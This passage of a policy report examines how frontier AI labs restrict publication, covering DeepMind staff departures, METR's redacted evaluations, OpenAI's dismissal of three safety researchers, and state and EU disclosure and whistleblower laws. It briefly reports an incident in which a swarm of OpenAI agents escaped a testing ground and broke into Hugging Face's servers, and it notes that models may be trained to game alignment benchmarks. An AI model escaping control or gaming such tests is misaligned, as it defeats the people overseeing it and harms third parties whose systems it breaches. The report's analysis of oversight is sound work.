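| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

DeepMind's fall looks dramatic, but this ratio depends on how fast a lab is growing as well as on how many people leave. If g is the lab's net growth over a year and q is the share of staff who leave, both as percentages of the staff at the start, then

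arrivals / departures = 1 + g / q

Suppose 10 per cent of a lab's staff leave every year. If the lab doubles in size in a year, it has 11 arrivals for each departure. If it grows by 10 per cent, it has two. The ratio of arrivals to departures can therefore fall from 11 to 2 without anyone becoming more likely to leave.

Zeki puts DeepMind's average growth in these jobs at 27 per cent a year since 2022. If growth had stayed at that rate, the share of staff leaving each year would have had to rise from about 2.5 to 27 per cent to account for the whole fall. If growth slowed, as it often does in a large organisation, the rise was smaller. The same formula makes Anthropic look better than it should, because its research and engineering staff grew by 152 per cent a year.

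Both of DeepMind's figures may also be unreliable. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in the second quarter of 2023, so if Zeki counted Brain's staff as new arrivals, the starting ratio is too high. Zeki compiled the data for the latest figure in August, about halfway through the quarter, and a few prominent departures that month could have affected it.

There is better evidence that DeepMind has become less attractive to new recruits. Its share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Publication limits might harm recruitment as much as retention, because a new graduate who wants to publish can apply elsewhere. However, DeepMind's share would also have fallen if it had hired as many people as before while its rivals opened European offices.

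### Why the timing proves little

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the deterioration coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers said the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. But DeepMind's ratio of 12 to 1 comes from the months just after February 2023, when Jeff Dean told Google's researchers to put products before papers, so the 2023 rule did not cause an immediate exodus.

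The six-month embargo became public in April 2025, between Zeki's two dates. Evidence that the ratio fell faster afterwards would help connect the embargo with departures, but two data points cannot show this. People were already leaving for Anthropic by then. In June, Fortune (2025) reported figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that moves between DeepMind and Anthropic favoured Anthropic by almost 11 to 1. Most of those moves probably took place before the press reported the embargo, although Carlini says that approval had been getting harder for several years.

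DeepMind was also the larger lab, which makes a lopsided ratio more likely. If DeepMind had 5,500 researchers and engineers and Anthropic had 500, and each lost 2 per cent of them to the other, 110 people would move to Anthropic and 10 to DeepMind. The ratio would be 11 to 1 even though staff at the two labs were equally likely to switch.

Employment contracts make the dates even less clear. DeepMind has used non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a time, and has put some senior researchers on a year of paid leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Someone who resigned over the embargo in April 2025 might not have joined another lab until April 2026. Data from public profiles could then make it look as if they left over a different event.

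### Pay, morale and the turn to products

Three current and two former staff told Nolan that researchers and engineers left DeepMind because of a mixture of large cash offers, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, sinking morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. They did not list publication rules as a reason. Zeki, an outside company, suggested the connection between those rules and the departures.

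Higher pay could easily outweigh a researcher's preference for publishing. A researcher who earns $1 million a year might want 25 per cent more to give up publishing, which is roughly the top of the range in Stern's study. A rival that bans publishing could then attract her with any salary above $1.25 million. Meta offered top researchers at rival labs as much as $100 million, according to The Decoder. Shares in a company that is about to go public are harder to value, but unlike a salary they come with a deadline, which gives people a reason to move now.

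Work at DeepMind had also become less pleasant for reasons unrelated to publishing. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed several release dates, and one engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June, citing the Pentagon deal as the trigger. A Google spokesperson said people regularly move between technology companies, and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work there.

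The shift to product work is the hardest of these explanations to separate from publication limits, because both have the same cause. After ChatGPT appeared, Google wanted to keep its methods from OpenAI and also wanted more people working on Gemini. The former engineer who spoke of joining a research lab complained that people "were asked to build products for Google". If people leave over product work, departures will rise as the rules tighten, even if nobody leaves because of the rules.

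In Zeki's breakdown by field, specialists in large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2 per cent of DeepMind's leavers in the past year and 15.6 per cent of its joiners. The embargo on generative AI papers could explain the difference, but so could high pay from rivals, who most want to hire these specialists.

The AlphaFold team is more informative, because the embargo probably did not apply to its work on protein structure. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind in the roughly five years since it appeared. The Financial Times reported in July that the lab had moved most of the original authors to other projects over the preceding year, some connected with Gemini. Reassignment is therefore a likelier cause of the departures than the embargo. But they may not need a special explanation, since an ordinary departure rate of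 11 per cent a year would remove about 13 of 29 people in five years.

Some of the best-known departures would be odd evidence that publication limits drive researchers away. Dean left in August 2026 to start a company with three other senior Google researchers, but he had announced the 2023 publication rule himself.

### Why leave one secretive lab for another?

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's count, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. So 60 per cent joined another frontier lab that also limits publication. If most of those who left DeepMind had done so to publish freely, more should have gone to universities or non-profits. Some of the other 40 per cent may have gone there, but Nolan's report gives no breakdown, and Hurd says an unusually large number left to start companies.

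One explanation is that limits vary with the type of research. Let W₁ and W₂ be a researcher's salaries at the old and new labs, s₁ and s₂ the shares of her work that each would let her publish, and V the yearly value she puts on being able to publish all of it. Leaving aside everything else about the two jobs, the move benefits her if

(W₂ − W₁) + V(s₂ − s₁) > 0

Suppose V is $100,000. A security researcher who could publish half of her work at DeepMind and 90 per cent at Anthropic gains the equivalent of $40,000 a year by moving, so she would move even for a slightly lower salary. Someone who designs faster training methods might be able to publish 10 per cent at either lab. The publishing term is then zero, however much that person values publishing, and the choice depends on salary.

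This fits Anthropic's distinction between safety and capabilities research, which can make the company more open than DeepMind for someone like Carlini but not for a specialist in training methods. Zeki's published figures don't show how many of the 25 per cent work on safety or security.

Researchers may also have few potential employers that let them publish freely. Someone who studies the largest models needs access to them, and an academic usually gets only what a company chooses to sell or share. At a university, Carlini could publish everything, but he could not change a frontier model before its release. A researcher in that position may accept some secrecy to get the access that makes the research worth doing.

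The reason for the secrecy probably also matters to some people. A researcher who believes that faster AI progress is dangerous may willingly keep a training method private but resent a rule that protects Gemini's market share. Others may choose a lab for its overall conduct. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance for the Pentagon, and some of the DeepMind staff who objected to Google's deal might have moved to Anthropic even if it published less.

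Sauermann and Roach expected that companies would be unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. Anthropic's success in hiring is weak evidence against this, because the company lets many of its researchers publish, and frontier labs can offer money and computing power that few employers in other fields could match.

If publication limits do drive out the researchers who care most about publishing, fewer people will leave over the limits as time goes on. In the hypothetical lab of 100 researchers, once the 15 who wanted 50 per cent more pay have left, managers can keep the ban and lose hardly anyone else over it. The lab then has fewer people to argue for releasing an awkward paper, as Carlini says he did for several years.

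## Can labs also control what outside evaluators and their own staff say?

Frontier labs can limit what people say about them even when nobody is trying to publish a paper. Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a lab's models or examine its safety practices. Some let the lab remove secrets from their reports in return for access. Employees have to protect company information, and some have also signed non-disparagement clauses, which forbid them to criticise the company.

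| Limit | What it restricts | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Publication review | Research papers | Current staff |
| Confidentiality | Non-public information in any form | Staff, former staff and evaluators |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, even if it reveals no secrets | Current or former staff who signed one |

Suppose a former DeepMind researcher writes a blog post that uses public benchmark scores to argue that Gemini is less reliable than Google claims. She no longer needs Google's approval and reveals no secrets, but a non-disparagement clause could still forbid the post. If the post instead praised Gemini but cited an unpublished test result, it would break confidentiality.

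### What evaluators see

Evaluators used to work mostly from outside the labs. OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is a regular evaluator. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 with ten working days of access to the model and its visible reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

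In 2026 labs began to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes one such project, in which METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI.

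The data that outside evaluators see would also be useful to competitors. Comparing compute figures with benchmark results could show which of Anthropic's investments worked, and a model's reasoning could help a rival train an imitation. Evaluators also remember what they learned after they return their laptops. Anthropic says it uses evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so Anthropic shows the evidence to outsiders who can report their conclusions.

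### The dispute over evaluators' publications

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But on 13 October Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to these sources, both labs had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, after the public promises. One source added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

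The labs feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was for lab employees to watch the evaluators at work, but staff would probably be less frank in interviews if colleagues were watching. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at a second lab at the same time. Applied to whole organisations, that rule would limit outside evaluation, because few groups have the necessary expertise. METR, for example, published an investigation of an incident at OpenAI in late August, while it also had people at Anthropic. A rule for individuals would be less restrictive, since METR could assign a separate team to each lab.

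Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before determined their own methods and findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it said, it kept a right to review and approve reports until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removed confidential details and let evaluators disclose large cuts.

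Anthropic concedes a good deal in its answer, because a right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control, even if it is temporary. Inexperienced evaluators may well misread a test, but Anthropic could point out the mistake or publish a reply without holding a veto. OpenAI describes a confidentiality rule, which is easier to reconcile with its promise. But even a small cut can matter, for example if it removes the one number that a conclusion depends on.

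METR's published terms show how much these arrangements vary:

| METR's work in 2026 | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|
| Report on several companies, February to March | They approved which non-public information METR could disclose |
| Summary for the Mythos 5.1 system card, September | Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off the final version |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that it had |

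The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic had the most say over the wording in September, when the text was going into its own safety document.

These terms have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, how it framed its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

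### What Anthropic cut from METR's November assessment

After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

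METR was free to publish these conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason is credible. METR was studying how a lab speeds up its research, and other labs would learn how to do the same from a detailed answer. Anthropic had also said since 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. But the same cuts protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so it is hard to infer the motive from them, as with OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4.

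### How to read a redacted report

Readers of a redacted report need to know how much is missing, or they might take the published evidence for all the evidence. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

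It also matters whether the evaluator can state a conclusion based on everything it saw. Suppose an evaluator has ten equally reliable estimates of how much a lab has sped up, and they average 2. The lab allows it to publish only four of them, which average 1.5. If the evaluator can also publish the overall average, readers can work out that the six hidden estimates average

(10 × 2 − 4 × 1.5) / 6 ≈ 2.3

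Readers would then know that the lab had hidden the more dramatic evidence. If the evaluator could publish only the four estimates, readers would believe the figure was 1.5. Real evidence is harder to average, but the example shows why a lab gains less from selective cuts when the evaluator controls the conclusion.

Readers can then compare the conclusion with whatever evidence remains. METR was able to publish an analysis of Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations for that lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than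 other companies do.

The public evidence is therefore consistent with METR's estimate that progress has doubled, but also with a much smaller change. It is less useful for checking the estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, because benchmark scores can rise for many reasons. Readers have to rely more on METR's judgement for that figure.

Another useful sign is whether the evaluator has published anything the company would dislike. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".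 METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, so it presumably could have removed the private wording and chose not to. This suggests that it did not use its redaction rights simply to avoid embarrassment.

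Even an honest evaluator with good access cannot fully replace public evidence. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature. An auditor normally checks a clear claim by an accepted method, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concluded that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders cannot examine.

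METR's assessment supports this argument. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Other specialists might have interpreted it differently, but they could not see it. Anthropic could partly remedy this by giving a second evaluator the same access and having it reach a conclusion before reading METR's. Agreement between the two would be reassuring, and Anthropic would not have to reveal anything to its competitors.

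### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on what a lab's employees are willing to tell them. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not name the organisation or describe the information.

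The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

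Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the company's work required a high degree of trust.

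Much of what the two sides say could be true at once. An employee whose job is to talk to METR may still send it a document that he has no permission to share. Removing the details he considers sensitive does not give him permission if company policy leaves that decision to someone else. But a company that wanted to punish staff for being too helpful to an evaluator could easily find a breach of some information rule. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules said, and whether OpenAI had let other people do the same.

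OpenAI can hardly publish the information it accuses them of mishandling, but it could say what kind of information it was and which procedure they ignored. That would help the remaining staff, who are likely to avoid even what is allowed if they don't know where their colleagues went wrong. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

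Caution among staff is harder to detect than a redaction. When Anthropic cuts a paragraph, METR knows what was in it and can tell readers that something is missing. If an engineer decides not to mention a worrying test result in an interview, METR may never find out, so its report won't show that anything was left out.

In a 2024 open letter quoted by Computer Weekly, AI company employees accepted that once a company has an anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, staff should use it first. Until then, they argued, current and former employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public. An organisation like METR could serve as the independent organisation, but only if staff know what they may show it. Legal protection for whistleblowers may also override some confidentiality terms.

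### Non-disparagement clauses at DeepMind

In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind challenged the non-disparagement clauses in their contracts. Google replied that it does not apply the clauses to former employees and has changed its new contracts.

The reply is reassuring for people who have left, but a company can change a practice more easily than a contract. A former employee who signed the old clause has to trust that Google will not apply it later, perhaps after an unusually damaging article. A written release would remove that risk. OpenAI sent one to former employees in May 2024, after Vox reported that people leaving the company could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a similar clause. The release did not cover agreements in which the company had made the same promise in return.

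Google's reply also leaves unclear the position of current staff on older contracts, who are neither former employees nor new recruits. These staff know the most about how publication review works now.

Some former DeepMind researchers have criticised the company openly. Nicholas Carlini complained about publication review when he left in 2025, and Alex Turner cited Google's Pentagon deal when he resigned in 2026. Their posts fit Google's statement that it leaves former employees alone. But these posts don't show that the clause had no effect, because people it deterred would not have posted.

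The clauses may also help explain why so much of the evidence about DeepMind's publication rules comes from unnamed people. Removing the clauses would probably not lead all those people to give their names. A researcher who describes an internal embargo to a journalist may be breaking confidentiality even if she supports the embargo, and she may want to keep her job.

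## What rules would keep review from being misused?

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require labs to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and some protect employees who warn the authorities about grave dangers. None of these laws requires a lab to publish a paper that its reviewers have refused. Universities and medical journals have older rules that deal directly with sponsors who want to suppress a result, but those rules depend on an independent institution that can refuse the sponsor.

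### Rules from universities and medicine

A company that funds university research usually gets a limited time, commonly one to three months, to read the paper before publication. The company can use this time to remove its confidential information and apply for patents. With a 90-day cap, an author who finished a draft on 1 March could post it on 30 May. Under a six-month embargo like the one reported at DeepMind, the same paper would wait until 1 September.

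A university can turn down a sponsor's money if the contract would let the sponsor veto publication, and the sponsor cannot fire the authors because it does not employ them. At a lab, the sponsor and the employer are the same company. Managers could promise a cap but change it later, and an author who objected would have to complain to the people who set it.

Medical journals adopted a stricter rule after drug companies blocked unwelcome results. In one case, Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper versions of the thyroid drug Synthroid worked as well as the original. The drug's maker had paid for the study under a contract that required the company's consent to publish. Dong withdrew the paper in early 1995, shortly before a leading journal was due to print it, and it did not appear until 1997. In 2001 the International Committee of Medical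 Journal Editors announced that its members' journals would not publish studies whose sponsors could withhold the results or had sole control of the data.

The editors had some power over drug companies because doctors pay attention to trials in these journals. AI labs need conferences much less, since they can reach most specialists by announcing a result in a preprint or blog post.

The 2001 rule also did not cover trials that nobody submitted. In 2005 the same journals began requiring researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient, so that outsiders would notice if the results never appeared. Registering every machine-learning experiment would be impractical, since some take only an afternoon. But a lab could publish a hash of each draft on the day it enters review, as Anthropic does for software flaws it has not yet revealed. Outsiders would then know how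 many drafts were waiting without learning what they contained. If a paper was later published, its authors could release the original draft to prove what it said before lawyers edited it.

AI conferences have gone less far. NeurIPS, for instance, asks authors to declare their funding and competing interests, but not what their employer cut from the paper. A conference could also ask whether the employer had the right to veto the paper or had changed its conclusions. Almost every author at a frontier lab would have to say yes to the veto question, and a conference that rejected all their papers would lose some of its best work. The question about changed conclusions would be more informative, if authors felt able to answer it honestly.

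In 2021, the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, issued recommendations on responsible publication, aimed mainly at getting researchers to consider how others might misuse their work. The recommendations address the danger of publishing too much, so a lab could follow most of them and still suppress an embarrassing paper.

### Safeguards inside a lab

A lab could make its review harder to abuse with written criteria, a deadline for reviewers, written reasons for every refusal, and an appeal to someone outside the product organisation. No frontier lab appears to have published a procedure with all four. Anthropic has published a criterion, the distinction between safety and capabilities research. Google's two-week rule in 2020 set how much notice authors had to give, but did not oblige reviewers to answer in that time. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns is not a process for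 appealing a refusal.

A deadline for reviewers achieves little unless the paper passes automatically when they miss it. Otherwise the author keeps waiting, as Timnit Gebru did at Google. With automatic approval, a reviewer who is short of time may refuse a paper to be safe. Requiring a written reason for each refusal makes this less tempting, because refusing takes more work than approving.

Written reasons let authors fix problems and let others check the decision later. However, courts can order a company to hand over its documents, so a lawyer may advise reviewers to keep their reasons vague. Requiring reviewers to choose from a short list of permitted grounds could help: error, legal risk, privacy, danger and commercial secrecy. A manager protecting a trade secret could then say so and would have less need to invent a scientific objection. The list would exclude embarrassment, though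 a reviewer could still cite legal risk to block an embarrassing paper.

An appeal is most useful when the two sides disagree about the science, because someone without a stake in the product can settle the question. The lab might bring in an outside scientist, under a confidentiality agreement like those evaluators sign, who could say whether an error justified a retraction or only a correction. An outsider would find it harder to judge whether a method was worth keeping from rivals, and the company would probably insist on deciding that itself.

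These safeguards cost little, but a company can drop them whenever they become inconvenient. A law would be harder to drop.

### What California makes labs publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to draft a policy framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The state now trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

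The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties:

- They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and explain any material change to it within 30 days.
- When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.
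- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.
- They must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

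The public sees only some of this material. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law, though from 2027 the emergency office will publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. Companies may cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they cut and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the original for five years. California requires this notice only for the documents the law covers, and METR had to negotiate the right to tell readers about Anthropic's cuts to its assessment.

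That redaction rule would also work for papers a lab refuses to publish. The lab could publish one line on each, giving its general subject and the reason for refusal, and keep the draft for five years. SB 53 does not require this, because its duties cover frameworks, assessments and incidents, not researchers' papers.

### Would SB 53 reach a refused paper?

The table applies SB 53 to five papers that a lab might refuse to publish. The first three resemble findings in earlier press reports or research.

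| Refused paper | Must the lab publish the finding? | Does SB 53 protect an author who reports the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's chatbot does worse than a rival's | No | No |
| AI will displace many office workers | No | No |
| A model reproduces copyrighted books | No | No |
| A chatbot recommends drug doses that could injure ten people | No | No |
| A new model gives expert help with making a deadly virus | A summary at release, if the finding is part of the lab's risk assessment | Yes, if the author's job includes managing such risks |

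Even in the last case, the lab does not have to publish the paper, and it could leave out details that would endanger the public. If a team found the problem in a side project rather than a formal assessment, the lab might argue that the finding did not belong in the summary.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Suppose a lab announces that its tests found no meaningful help from its model with biological weapons, while withholding an internal study that did find such help. The announcement could well be misleading even if every sentence in it is true of the tests it mentions. This provision is the closest the law comes to banning the publication of only flattering results, but it does not cover jobs, copyright or benchmark scores.

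The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one violation costs a company less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

SB 53's definitions did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other kinds of incident require catastrophic harm, a physical injury after someone steals or alters the model's weights, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked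 California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Since the law can miss an actual break-in, it is even less likely to cover a paper warning that one might happen.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

SB 53 forbids labs to punish certain employees for reporting dangers, or to make them sign contracts that prevent such reports. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

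Such an employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, the public and outside evaluators. This section of SB 53 would therefore not protect an author who posted a refused paper online or sent it to an evaluator such as METR, even if the paper described a catastrophic risk.

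The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Courts can order a temporary remedy before the trial, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

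Critics of California's AI law have mostly objected to who is left out of its whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text refers only to employees and does not mention contractors or former employees. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, or whether "Attorney General" means the state or U.S. Attorney General. An employee would want to ask a lawyer about both points before sending anything.

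Everyone else at a Californian lab must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this law covers employees in every industry, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. A training engineer could use it to report that the company had published a misleading risk summary, because that would break SB 53, but an economist would have no violation to report if the company refused to publish their paper on job losses.

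Bills in Congress would lower the threshold for protecting whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the country's security or to people's health or safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that this threshold is much lower than SB 53's 50 victims. The researcher who wrote the hypothetical paper on drug doses might well qualify under it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Both the bill and the amendment were still proposals in August. Sayidali and colleagues advocate such laws, but they also identify gaps in the bills. Even the broadest version would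 protect only warnings about danger, and many of the papers that labs have reportedly blocked contained nothing dangerous.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, includes most of California's publication duties, among them the redaction rule and the ban on misleading statements. It also uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

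| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower section in the act | Yes | No |
| Can the supervising office add publication duties? | No general power | Yes |

The last difference could matter most for research. New York's new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may consider extra reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could conceivably ask labs how many safety papers they had held back and why. Nothing suggests it plans to, and a lab would probably challenge a rule that went far beyond catastrophic risk.

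New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and New York is the exception. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

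In September 2026, California added two related laws that create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Later that month, the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that commits them to using outside auditors and having an independent committee review the auditors' findings. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the laws and the accord. Better auditors could make it harder to hide a dangerous result from everyone, but neither the laws nor the accord, as described, gives a lab's own researchers a right to publish.

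According to a European Commission summary, the EU's AI Act requires, for general-purpose models, technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a summary of the training data. The Commission describes only the training data summary as public. An author may learn from it that a model was trained on certain kinds of books, but not whether the model can recite them, which the disputed papers on memorisation tested.

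Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk to include foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. This definition sets no minimum number of victims and includes subjects that SB 53 does not cover, such as discrimination. But a company can meet the duty to evaluate its models without letting its evaluators write a paper.

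The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office also runs an anonymous whistleblower tool, which anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models can use, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. That is many more people than SB 53 protects. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that users should hear within 14 working days whether the office can handle their case, and normally get feedback within three months. Until 2 August, EU law did not automatically protect users from retaliation for reports about the AI Act. A researcher could use the tool to report that a lab had hidden a serious incident. The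 office would probably have to turn away a complaint that a lab had refused to publish a paper, because the refusal is not in itself an infringement.

### Would labs do less research?

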